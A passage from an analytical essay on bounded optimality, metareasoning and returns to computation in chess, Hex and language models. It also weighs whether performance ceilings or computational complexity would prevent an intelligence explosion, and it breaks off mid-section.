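Russell and Subramanian illustrated their results with a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends it to a bin. The next letter arrives at a random time, and if the machine hasn't finished reading the current letter by then, it has to put that letter in a reject bin. They assumed 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 units, where a network that runs for time $t$ is right with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$. That is 59% after 1 unit and 93% after 3, close to methods A and B.

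They compared four programs. One ran the best sequence of networks, and another ran the best single network. The other two followed rules of thumb, one choosing the network that would finish in time for 50% of letters and the other choosing the network that would finish in time for 90%. The scores of the best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% higher with the same hardware. The 90% rule did badly when letters arrived quickly, and the 50% rule did badly when they arrived slowly. When they made the arrival times less predictable, the sequence's score hardly fell and its lead over the best single network grew.

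Russell and Subramanian proved that at least one best sequence runs its networks in order of increasing accuracy, which leaves $2^{40}$ candidates, or about a trillion. Their algorithm finds a best sequence in only about a million steps by building it up from shorter sequences.

A gain of 7% is useful in a sorting office but small compared with the gains an intelligence explosion would require. It is also weak evidence about software in general, because the accuracy curve was an assumption and the competing programs could only run ready-made networks in some order. A program that read postcodes in a completely different way might have done far better, but no such program was among the candidates.

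### Stopping at "good enough"

Research on limited decision makers is much older than bounded optimality. Doyle's *Bounded Rationality* (1998) defines the general term in its title as "rationality as exhibited by decision makers of limited abilities". In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people set an "aspiration level" and take the first option that exceeds it, instead of searching through every option for the best one. He called this satisficing. For example, someone looking for a flat might take the first one with two bedrooms and an affordable rent.

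Satisficing can work very well. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes a simulated contest by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, in which a satisficing procedure matched or beat more sophisticated statistical methods. Das argues that a simple procedure can win such a contest only if it is the better method of inference or has useful information about the environment built in. Bounded optimality explains why a designer should use it in either case.

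Satisficing provides no way to choose the aspiration level or to compare one rule of thumb with another. In the deadline example, a designer who accepts any method that is right at least half the time might stop at A and score 0.60, while one who insists on 90% ends up with B and scores 0.475. Researchers have calculated the best aspiration level for some problems, but Russell and Subramanian object that this work kept the rest of the agent's design fixed. No change of aspiration level would produce the program that scores 0.775, because that program has a different design.

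### Thinking about what to think about

Another approach is to treat each computation as an action with benefits and drawbacks. I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that an agent should maximise expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning.

Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented in 1987, gives an example from intensive care. A computer has to estimate the probability that a patient with breathing problems has a certain condition, then decide whether to give an expensive treatment. It can use random simulation, which keeps getting more precise, or it can start with the connections between symptoms and diseases that doctors consider most important, which helps more at first but less later. Horvitz multiplies the value of a more precise answer by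 a discount for delay. Simulation is worth more if the patient is fairly stable, but if the patient suddenly shows signs of low oxygen, the discount becomes steeper and the quicker method is worth more. The paper's curves are illustrations and don't come from measurements of patients.

Horvitz was already using the term "bounded optimality" in a narrower sense. His system picks the available strategy with the highest net value for the problem at hand. Russell and Subramanian's definition covers the whole program, including the part that picks the strategy.

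Russell and Eric Wefald applied metareasoning to game playing. Chess has an enormous number of possible lines of play, but human players seem to examine only a few dozen. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) gives the example of a good move to which the opponent has an obviously stupid reply. Working out how to win after that reply wastes time, because the opponent probably won't play it. His method chooses the computations expected to improve the decision fastest, and he reports very good results in searching game trees.

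But choosing the best computation is itself a computation that takes time. Suppose the agent in the deadline example needs 1.5 seconds to work out whether A or B is better for the question at hand. It now misses every 2-second deadline and scores 0.475, less than if it had used A without thinking. Perhaps it should first consider whether the choice is worth thinking about, but that takes time too.

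Das traces this regress in the work of the economist John Conlisk. Let $P$ be the original problem and $F(P)$ the problem of solving $P$ while taking the effort of thinking into account. Solving $F(P)$ also takes effort, so the agent should really solve $F(F(P))$, then $F(F(F(P)))$, and so on forever. Horvitz solves this by limiting the effort spent at the higher level, with the limit chosen by experience or a rule of thumb. Most researchers stop at the first level and hope it is good enough.

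Bounded optimality avoids the regress because it applies to the program as a whole. Time the program spends on metareasoning counts against its score like any other delay. The best program checks the deadline if that takes a hundredth of a second, but not if it takes 1.5 seconds. Russell concludes that for a limited system "there is no notion of rational action that makes sense". We can only ask how to configure the system so that it does best on average.

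### Matching the best program on a faster machine

An exact bounded optimum is fragile. As the deadline example shows, a small change in the machine's speed can change which program is best, so a proof about one computer may not apply to next year's model. Computer scientists have the same problem with running times, and they solve it by ignoring constant factors. Russell and Subramanian did something similar with asymptotic bounded optimality. Let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the lowest score that program $l$ gets on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

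$$V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}) \;\leq\; V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here $kM$ is the machine $M$ running $k$ times faster. The program may need a faster machine to match the best competing program, but the same speed-up must be enough no matter how hard the problems get.

Good methods for sorting a list of $n$ names take about $n \log_2 n$ steps, and a crude one that compares every name with every other takes about $n^2$. A program that takes $5n \log_2 n$ steps meets Russell and Subramanian's definition, because a machine five times faster makes up for the extra steps. The crude method doesn't meet it, because the speedup it needs grows with the list, from 100 times for 1,000 names to 50,000 times for a million. Russell and Subramanian prove that for problems like this, where a program only has to return a correct answer as soon as possible, their definition coincides with the standard notion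 of an optimal algorithm.

They apply the constant $k$ to the machine's speed, not to the time allowed. The choice makes no difference for sorting, but many agents face fixed deadlines and decide when to stop computing. Letting such a program run $k$ times longer would change its task.

A second version of the definition uses average scores instead of worst cases. In the deadline example, the best score on the original machine is 0.775. B alone scores 0.95 on a machine twice as fast, so B qualifies with $k = 2$. A alone scores 0.60 at any speed, so it never qualifies. B is "basically along the right lines", in Russell and Subramanian's phrase, even though A does better on the machine the designer has.

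The value of asymptotic bounded optimality depends on the size of $k$. A constant of 4 amounts to two doublings of hardware speed. Levin search also has a constant, but it can easily be $10^{30}$. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program for an interesting task unless $k$ were enormous.

### The price of not knowing the deadline

The constant is known exactly for one common difficulty. Many algorithms must be given their running time at the start and produce no useful result if stopped early. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999) calls these contract algorithms. But an agent in the real world often doesn't know how much time it has, so it needs an algorithm that can be interrupted at any time.

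We can turn the first kind into the second by running the algorithm again and again with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, keeping the result of the latest finished run. The runs finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run finishes. An agent interrupted just before 15 seconds has to use the result of its 4-second run, so it has spent 3.75 times as long as that result required. In general, the run with budget $2^{j+1}$ finishes at time $2^{j+2} - 1$, and just before then the latest result comes from the run with budget $2^j$. The ratio is

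$$\frac{2^{j+2} - 1}{2^j} = 4 - \frac{1}{2^j}$$

which gets closer and closer to 4 but never reaches it. So on a machine four times faster, an interruption at any time $t$ after the first run finds a result at least as good as the original machine could have produced if it had known about $t$ from the start.

The best multiplier for the budget is 2. If each budget is $b$ times the last, the same calculation gives a ratio that approaches $b^2/(b-1)$. This is lowest at $b = 2$, where it equals 4, and is 4.5 at both $b = 1.5$ and $b = 3$. No sequence of budgets on a single processor can guarantee a ratio below 4.

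Russell and Subramanian used this trick to build "universal" programs. They take the best program for a deadline of 1 unit, the best for 2 units, the best for 4 and so on, and run them in that order. On a machine four times faster, the resulting program does at least as well as the best program for any particular pattern of deadlines. (If its parts are only asymptotically bounded-optimal, the factor is four times the largest of their constants.) When an answer loses value with time but there is no deadline, the program also needs a rule for when to stop, so they give it a target quality. This target is like Simon's aspiration level, except that the designer calculates it from the best program's performance.

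At every arrival rate tested, a universal program running the mail sorter on the faster machine had higher throughput and accuracy than the best specialised program on the original machine. An agent that doesn't know how long it can think therefore needs at most four times the speed to match one that knows exactly.

### Which tasks, and who finds the program?

The bounded optimum depends on the probabilities $p(E)$, just as AIXI depends on the weights it gives to environments. If all the messages sent to the agent that earns rewards by decrypting them use one RSA key, the best program has the key's two prime factors written into it and reads every message almost immediately. If each message uses a new key, chosen at random from an astronomical number of possible keys, no memory could hold all the factors. The best program for the same machine then has to factor keys quickly, if that is possible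 at all, which would take a major discovery in mathematics.

Das considers the choice of tasks one of two serious problems with bounded optimality. A designer's beliefs about what the agent will face may be completely wrong. An agent built for many tasks also has to divide its memory and time among them, so the best general program may be worse at each task than a specialised program on the same machine. He imagines an agent that manages someone's finances, trading shares but also paying the mortgage. If we tested it only on trading, we might wrongly conclude that it was badly designed. Das recommends testing agents on the problems they would meet in the real world.

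Das's other problem with the definition is that it gives no way to find the best program. In the example with a single RSA key, the program containing the two factors belongs to $\mathcal{L}_M$ whether or not anyone knows them. The bounded optimum is therefore close to the maximum reward, even if nobody can ever write the program that achieves it. In Das's words, bounded optimality has "shifted the burden of rationality to the designer". He thinks this is still an improvement, because the designer has to solve the problem only once, while an agent that reasons about its own reasoning has to solve it for every decision. But he expects that for any reasonably complex task, it will be extremely hard to find the best program or prove that a program is the best.

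Learning makes the best possible performance even harder to determine. Das describes an agent that makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and finds out after each one whether it was right. Even if the limits on its computation are specified exactly, nobody can say which learning method would score highest, because no method is clearly best across different subjects. He mentions one famous exception, the problem of a gambler who chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown but fixed odds. The best strategy is known if later winnings count for less at a constant rate, and researchers greeted its discovery as almost miraculous.

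Russell and Subramanian obtained a more modest guarantee for their class of programs. Suppose a learning algorithm finds methods that each score within 0.01 of the best possible for their running time, and estimates each score to within 0.01. The program built from these methods then scores within 0.03 of the bounded optimum, with high probability. For some kinds of method, the number of training examples needed grows only polynomially with the methods' complexity.

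In that result, the learning takes place outside the agent and uses none of its resources. Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent that learns while it works may have no stable best configuration if its program is too small to cover everything it will encounter. It would have to adapt to its current circumstances and "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete". Self-modification would then be a routine part of performing well on a fixed machine and wouldn't necessarily lead to a lasting rise in capability.

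### Human minds as limited machines

Psychologists use the same idea to explain human errors, in a method called resource-rational analysis. They make assumptions about the brain's speed and memory and about the tasks people usually face, work out the best program, and check whether people make the same mistakes as that program. Suppose the machine in the deadline example ran at half speed. B would take 6 seconds and miss every deadline, so the best program would use A for everything and get 40% of its answers wrong. An observer who ignored the deadlines might call this irrational, but no program could do better on that machine. Das adds that a rule of thumb that looks poor on one problem may free time and memory for others.

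Russell notes that such explanations work "if you make enough assumptions", which is their main weakness. A researcher who is free to choose both the machine and the tasks can make many mistakes look optimal, so an explanation is convincing only if independent evidence supports those choices. Russell sees no reason to assume that nature has found the best way to configure a human brain.

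## How much does more computation improve performance, and is there a ceiling?

The bounded optimum depends on the machine, and a faster machine often has a higher one. We write $B(c)$ for the best score that any program can reach on a machine of speed $c$. In the deadline example, $B$ is a step function that stays at 0.775 until the machine is 50% faster than the original and then jumps to 0.95. $B$ never falls as $c$ increases, because a program on a faster machine can always wait and act exactly when the slower machine would have acted.

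An AI benefits more from extra computing power where the curve of best possible performance against computation is steeper. Nobody can measure this curve for an interesting task, because that would require the best program at every speed. Researchers can only measure how particular programs improve with more computation. The true curve lies on or above those measurements, so a measured curve may flatten because of a limit in the task or only because of a limit in the program.

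### A price on information

A simple model of how performance rises with effort comes from Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. Their agent starts with habits, described by the probability $p_0(x)$ that it would choose option $x$ without thinking. Thinking changes these probabilities to $p(x)$, and the agent pays for the change. It maximises

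$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The first sum is the expected utility, where $U(x)$ is the value of option $x$. The second sum measures, in bits, how far the agent's choices have moved from its habits, and $1/\beta$ is the amount of utility subtracted for each bit. If $1/\beta$ is zero, the agent always picks the best option, as it would with unlimited computation. If $1/\beta$ is extremely large, the agent keeps to its habits.

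The logarithm follows from three assumptions: the computation needed to reach an outcome depends only on the outcome's probability, less probable outcomes need more computation, and the amounts needed for successive steps add up. For example, narrowing 1,024 equally likely options to 32 takes 5 bits, and narrowing those 32 to one takes another 5.

Suppose only one of the 1,024 options is any good, and the agent has no idea which. The cost then depends on how reliably it wants to choose that option:

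| Chance of choosing the good option | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 |
| 75% | 6.7 |
| 90% | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 |

Each percentage point costs more than the last. The first 50 cost about 0.08 bits each on average, and the last ten about 0.15.

How many bits the agent should use depends on the penalty for each one. If the good option is worth 1 and the others nothing, then at a penalty of 0.2 per bit the agent does best with only a 3% chance of finding the good option. At 0.1 the best chance is 50%, and at 0.05 it is 99.9%. So although returns diminish all along the curve, a fourfold reduction in the penalty takes the agent from almost always missing the good option to almost always finding it.

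How long a search takes depends on the search method as well as the number of bits of information it requires. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) works out the relation for a blind search, in which the agent draws options at random until it finds a good one. The number of bits is then the base-2 logarithm of the average number of draws, so 10 bits correspond to 1,024 draws and 20 bits to about a million. But if the options are in alphabetical order and the agent knows the name it wants, it can find that name among 1,024 with about ten comparisons.

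The gap can be much wider in the other direction. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, naming the best one takes at most 5 bits, but no existing computer may be able to work out which move that is. Ortega and Braun leave for future work how the costs in their model relate to the time and memory that algorithms need. Their model measures how selective a choice is, and we can't convert that into compute without knowing the search method.

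Ortega and Braun also give an example closer to ordinary computation. An agent draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and keeps track of the highest number so far. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest number after $m$ draws averages $m/(m+1)$, which is 0.5 after one draw, 0.9 after nine and 0.99 after 99. If each draw subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's payoff, the agent should stop once the expected gain from another draw is less than that amount. In Ortega and Braun's version, the numbers run from 1 to 10 and each draw subtracts 0.02, so the agent should stop after about 35 draws.

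This curve has a ceiling because no number is higher than 1. If the numbers instead have no upper limit but high ones are rare, with the share of numbers above $v$ equal to $e^{-v}$, the highest of $m$ draws averages $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$. Returns diminish here too, since after the first few draws every tenfold increase in $m$ adds only about 2.3, but the average has no ceiling.

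### Worlds with a ceiling

Hutter points out that there could be no intelligence explosion in a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe games. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that programs easily learn by playing themselves, so a faster computer would only make the same moves sooner. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but real players can only get closer to it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

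The Legg-Hutter measure seems to extend this ceiling to intelligence in general, because it gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, with AIXI at the top. Hutter doesn't take this ceiling at face value, which he writes would make an intelligence explosion impossible, partly because the scores depend on the choice of scale.

Suppose a chess program improves steadily, so that its intelligence $I$ is 0.9 at time 0.9 and 0.99 at time 0.99, and reaches the perfect score of 1 at time 1. If we measure the same program by $1/(1-I)$ instead, its intelligence is 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and infinite at time 1. The program plays the same games in both cases. Hutter prefers the original scale because an extra 0.001 seems to him a tiny improvement wherever it occurs. Chalmers had made the opposite point two years earlier, that if an argument for an explosion works on one scale, it almost certainly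 fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He concluded that the argument is interesting only for scales that roughly match our intuitions about intelligence.

Hutter's rescaling does have a practical meaning, though. If $I$ is the share of tasks that an agent gets right, then $1/(1-I)$ is the average number of tasks per mistake. Two autopilots that land safely 99.9% and 99.9999% of the time differ by less than 0.001 in $I$, but $1/(1-I)$ shows that the first crashes on average once every thousand flights and the second once every million. The rescaled measure is clearly better for landing aircraft, though $I$ is good enough for a quiz with a hundred questions.

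### Speed and intelligence

Even if there is a ceiling, agents that reach it can still differ in speed. Hutter therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which he defines as a rapid increase in computational resources. If a simulated society of human minds and its environment suddenly ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice nothing unless they looked at the outside world, which would seem to have slowed down. The speedup would let them do a century of research in about five weeks of outside time, but it would not make any of them more intelligent.

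Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to think between observations, so its decisions should improve until it has extracted all it can from the available information. The extra computing power could instead support more inhabitants of the same ability. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make better decisions.

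He admits that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. Many algorithms give better answers with more time, so running them faster improves the answers they reach by a deadline. People outside the simulated society would also care what it had invented by next month, whether through speed or intelligence. Chalmers similarly argues, in discussing diminishing returns, that even a limited rise in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if it came with a large increase in speed.

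Hutter writes that an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" if the society's computational resources stay fixed, even if its algorithms improve. Fixed resources limit how well any program can perform, which gives his conclusion some support. But the conclusion also depends on the gap between today's software and the best possible program being small or hard to close, and he doesn't estimate that gap.

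### Chess on old computers

Chess provides one measure of how much software improvements can raise performance on fixed hardware. Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 analysis, estimates how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software.

The analysis uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated $d$ points higher should score an average of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 91%. In 10,000 simulated matches, the program Stockfish 8 played against other engines and against versions of itself that could examine fewer positions. Benchmarks of old processors then gave the year when a computer of each speed was available.

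Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 million instructions per second, and a desktop computer from 1994 could run 70 million. The newer software's advantage was equivalent to at most two to three orders of magnitude more compute. The simulation didn't limit memory to what old computers had, so it somewhat overstates this advantage. The advantage shrank on even slower machines, where hardly any program can do much.

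Hutter's doubt about an explosion with fixed resources looks too strong if a gain of 100 to 1,000 times counts as one. However, programmers took more than two decades to achieve that gain, and only in a single game. The analysis also suggests that the remaining gains on very slow machines are limited, and includes a guess that they will never total more than a factor of 1,000.

On modern machines, extra thinking time seems to help the best engines less and less. In a test reported in rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, engines with two seconds per move played against copies of themselves with one second. The second column gives the score of the copy with more time:

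| Engine | Score | Elo gain | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon 2.0 (rated about 3600) | 59.8% | 68 | 73.4% |
| Dragon 2.5 (about 3650) | 57.4% | 52 | 75.8% |
| Stockfish 14 (about 3700) | 55.4% | 38 | 84.1% |

The Elo gain from more time falls steadily as engines get stronger. A ceiling could cause this, but so could the rising share of draws, because draws pull every score towards 50%. When draws are excluded, the advantage doesn't decline steadily. The copy with more time won between six and seven games for each loss with Dragon 2.0, about four with Dragon 2.5 and about five with Stockfish 14.

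Members of the computer chess forum TalkChess have long argued about this effect. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair tested the engine Gaviota and found that the gains per doubling shrank much less when he left out the draws. In another thread, *Elo points gain from doubling time*, H. G. Muller imagines a player who draws 90% of the games, wins 9.9% and loses 0.1%. This player has an Elo lead of only about 34 points, despite winning 99 games for each loss.

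Draws probably put a ceiling on chess ratings. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of seminar notes, defines a player as top-class if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible opponent, including a perfect one. An expected score of 25% corresponds to a rating deficit of just under 200 points. According to the notes, the best current engines are plausibly top-class, as long as they vary their moves a little so that opponents can't prepare for them. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, perfect play has a rating in the 3800s at most. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, also expects ratings to stop at around 4000 because neither side can force a win, but his figure is a guess.

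A rating of 3800 is 950 points above Kasparov's. Human and engine ratings are only roughly comparable, but taken literally, the gap implies that a world champion would score less than half a point on average in a hundred games against a perfect player. Chess therefore has a ceiling, but it is far above the best humans. An engine rated 3400 would already score about 96% against the champion, so most of the later progress is visible only in games between engines.

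### Hex and the price of perfect play

The board game Hex makes a ceiling easier to see, because draws are impossible and a program called MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. The players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how performance in Hex depends on both compute and task difficulty.

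Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, which learns a game by playing against itself and searches through possible moves to improve on the network's first choice. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks varied in size and length of training. Jones saved 2,800 versions during training and had them play about 700 million games against each other. Jones then used matches against MoHex to set the rating of perfect play.

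On every board, the best rating at each level of compute stayed flat at first, while the networks played no better than chance. It then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it flattened again at perfect play. During this rise, an agent with twice as much compute as its opponent won roughly two thirds of the games.

Each increase of one in the board's width raised the ceiling, perfect play, by 500 Elo points relative to random play and multiplied the training compute needed to reach it by seven. A thousandfold increase in compute would extend perfect play to a board only three or four rows larger. If the trend continued, perfect play on a 19 × 19 board would take about 280 million times as much compute as on a 9 × 9 board.

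Agents can also use compute to think during a game. Jones varied the number of positions examined per move from one to 512 and found that, for a given strength on the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training reduced the thinking needed by a factor of about 15. An agent that had to examine 60 positions per move could then reach the same strength by examining four. The extra training is worthwhile for an agent that will play many games, because training happens once and thinking is repeated at every move. Neither kind of compute could raise play above the ceiling, and for any one network the benefit of more thinking levelled off.

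Jones noticed that a simple game gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. The game is a contest version of Ortega and Braun's urn, and Jones thinks its match with Hex may be a coincidence. It still shows that, near a ceiling, the benefit of more compute depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, going from 99 draws to 198 raises the average highest number only from 0.990 to 0.995, but the player with 198 draws still wins two contests out of three against the player with 99.

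*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports similar straight lines for Connect Four and Pentago. It also examines DeepMind's original training runs for AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which improved very little in their later stages. If the relationship from the smaller games also holds for Go and chess, networks up to 100 times larger would have become stronger with the same training time, and the lack of improvement would reflect the size of the networks rather than a limit of the games.

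### Returns to compute in language models

Nobody knows what perfect play would be for a language model, so the evidence consists of trends. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, bring many of them together and show how much they depend on the scale. The basic measure is the loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts text that it hasn't seen before. Some of the loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. The rest falls as a power of effective training compute $C$:

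$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, and $\alpha$ is small. With the widely used estimate of $\alpha$ from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, halving this part of the loss takes about 90 times as much compute. Once errors on tasks are rare, the error rate falls in about the same proportion, so halving it also takes about 90 times as much compute.

These returns look terrible, but the picture changes for long tasks. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps, a single mistake ruins it, and each step goes wrong independently with probability $\epsilon$. The longest task that the model completes with probability $q$ then has about $-\ln(q)/\epsilon$ steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If we start from an error rate of 1% per step, the same progress looks like this on three scales:

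| Training compute | Errors per step | Longest task with 50% success | Success on a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 steps | 0.004% |
| 90 | 0.5% | 138 steps | 0.7% |
| 8,100 | 0.25% | 277 steps | 8% |
| 729,000 | 0.125% | 554 steps | 29% |

Accuracy on a single step rises from 99% to almost 99.9%, nearly its ceiling, while the length of the longest task that can be completed keeps doubling without limit. The success rate on a 1,000-step task starts near zero, rises quickly, and would level off near 100% with enough compute. Task length is a practical form of Hutter's rescaled measure because it is proportional to one divided by the error rate.

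This calculation simplifies real tasks. An agent that checks its work can correct mistakes and so complete longer tasks, but one that misunderstands the goal may get every later step wrong. The factor of 90 also applies to only one training method, and better methods raise effective compute without new chips. Still, the table shows that a benchmark score close to 100% is poor evidence that the underlying ability has stopped improving.

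Scores on individual benchmarks usually follow an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of compute increases. Fogelson and colleagues also discuss an index that combines many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. This index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount. The trend has no visible ceiling, but compute must grow exponentially for the index to keep rising at a steady pace.

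Models can also use more compute when they answer a question, for example by making many attempts while a program checks each one. The logarithm of the success rate after $k$ attempts is often close to $ak^b$, where $a$ and $b$ are negative. With $a = -2$ and $b = -0.5$, chosen only for illustration, the success rate is 14% after one attempt, 82% after 100 and 98% after 10,000. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so this curve has to flatten. The length of tasks that models can complete has no such limit in theory, but so far it has also shown sharply diminishing returns to extra compute used when answering.

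Together with Jones's results, this suggests that longer thinking can't replace better training indefinitely. If an AI could buy more computing time but couldn't improve its training, its gains would probably shrink on most scales.

### What a ceiling excludes

A limit on intelligence is only one of several things that could prevent an explosion. Chalmers sorts them into three groups:

- Structural obstacles would stop self-improvement itself. Intelligence may have a limit close to the human level, humans may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains may shrink with each generation.
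- Correlation obstacles would make the explosion unimportant. An AI might keep getting better at programming, for instance, without getting better at science or anything else that people care about.
- Manifestation obstacles would prevent people or machines from using an ability that they have. Examples are wars, shortages of energy, laws against building such systems and a simple lack of interest.

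Chalmers also considers the possibility that self-improvement gets stuck far below the ceiling, at a design that no small change can improve. He thinks this is unlikely to stop progress near the human level, because a design can vary in an enormous number of ways and a good designer can jump to a very different one.

A ceiling on performance rules out a permanent lead on the scale to which it applies. If one developer's effective compute triples every year and another's grows ninefold, Fogelson and colleagues prove that the performance gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing on any scale with an upper limit, as long as performance never falls when compute rises. On scales without an upper limit, the gap usually closes only if performance grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, an extremely slow rate, where $C$ is effective compute. If performance is proportional to $\log C$, the gap keeps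 growing forever.

A ceiling on performance does not rule out a large temporary lead, because the gap widens before it closes, and the whole process may take a long time. It also does not limit the effects of an AI's actions. For example, an AI's failure rate cannot fall below zero, but if the rate halves while the average harm per failure triples, the expected harm rises by half.

Contests are another exception. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage on the bounded scale might decide which of them survives or gains power. He compares this to races won by a fraction of a second, but admits that the analogy is weak. Fogelson and colleagues give the more ordinary example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. The developer with more compute may win every time, even when the difference in quality is too small to notice. But this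 requires a reliable way to measure performance. If chance also affects the result, the developer's advantage can shrink as the difference in quality shrinks.

The ceiling argument is strongest if humans are already close to the top. Hutter doubts that they are. Dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans are more intelligent than dogs, and he sees no good reason for the series to end with us. But he accepts that humans could be near the top. Some behaviour that once seemed irrational turned out to suit people's actual goals, so humans may be better at achieving their goals than they appear.

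The answer could also differ from task to task. Humans can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but in chess they were about a thousand Elo points below the probable ceiling. AI research is the most important task for an intelligence explosion, so a ceiling would prevent one only if it were low for AI research. The evidence from games and language models doesn't show that it is.

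## Do hard computational problems rule out rapid self-improvement?

Even if AI research has a high ceiling, approaching it might take so much computation that self-improvement slows down instead of speeding up. Several critics have argued this from computational complexity. Many tasks that an intelligent agent faces, such as planning a route or a schedule, are NP-hard, so solving them exactly can take an enormous amount of computation. If designing a better AI is a task of this kind, each AI will be harder to design than the one before it.

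The argument holds if AI research includes one unavoidable step in which the work grows faster than the abilities of the AIs doing it, even if some other tasks are easy. A faster machine or a clever shortcut would then only delay the slowdown.

### Naam's calculation

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam quantified this idea in a 2014 blog post, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. He used the example of computational chemistry, which remains difficult even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to $N^2$, where $N$ is the size of the system being modeled. Naam supposed, by analogy, that the work of designing a mind might grow as the square of its intelligence.

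Suppose a designer of ability $A$ can do $A$ units of work in the time available, and a mind of ability $I$ takes $I^2$ units to design. The best mind the designer can produce then has ability $I = \sqrt{A}$. An AI twice as able as the team that built it has $A = 2$, so it can design a successor of ability 1.41, only about 70% of its own. Naam commented that this is "not escape velocity", meaning that it would not lead to runaway self-improvement.

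The calculation is inconsistent, however. In these units the original team, with ability 1, could only have built a mind of ability 1, yet Naam assumes that it built one of ability 2. To do so, the team must be able to do 4 units of work. An AI with twice the team's ability can then do 8 units, which is enough to build a successor of ability $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83. This successor is 41% more able than its designer, rather than 30% less able as Naam calculated. The essayist Gwern, who quotes Naam at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects more simply that an AI can always match its own ability by copying itself.

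Naam's follow-up post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, avoids the problem. It defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development, and starts with an entity of intelligence 1 that can create one of intelligence 2. A reader, Paul Baumbart, had graphed how intelligence grows from there under various assumptions about difficulty. If the work needed to create an entity of intelligence $I$ grows as $I^p$, and every generation gets the same amount of time, a designer of ability $A$ produces a successor of ability $2A^{1/p}$. With $p = 1$, ability doubles every generation. With $p = 2$, it goes from 1 to 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and levels off at 4. Naam concluded that "almost any non-linear difficulty in boosting intelligence means that no runaway occurs".

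The same formula shows how much depends on the exponent. The last column below gives each AI ten times as much computing power and assumes that it does ten times as much work:

| Work to design a mind of ability $I$ | Ability levels off at | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| $I^{1.2}$ | 64 | 6.4 million |
| $I^2$ | 4 | 40 |
| $I^3$ | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| $e^I$ | 3.1 | 6.1 |

Naam would count an exponent of 1.2 as a case without a runaway because it is non-linear. But the process still ends with an AI 64 times as able as the team that started it, so only the rows with higher exponents support his argument.

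The levelling off also depends on giving each generation the same amount of time and making it start from scratch. Suppose instead that each AI keeps working until it has designed a successor twice as able as itself. With $p = 2$, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, but the designer is twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. Ability then keeps rising at a steady rate, without accelerating.

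### From hard problems to weak AI

The computer scientist Drew McDermott used P ≠ NP to argue against an intelligence explosion. If no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems, no amount of self-improvement will discover one. The AI risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that an explosion doesn't require a method that solves every instance of these problems. An AI only has to do better than its predecessor on the instances it encounters. This answers the argument from P ≠ NP but leaves open how much work each improvement takes.

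Gwern tried to write out every step between hard problems and weak AI:

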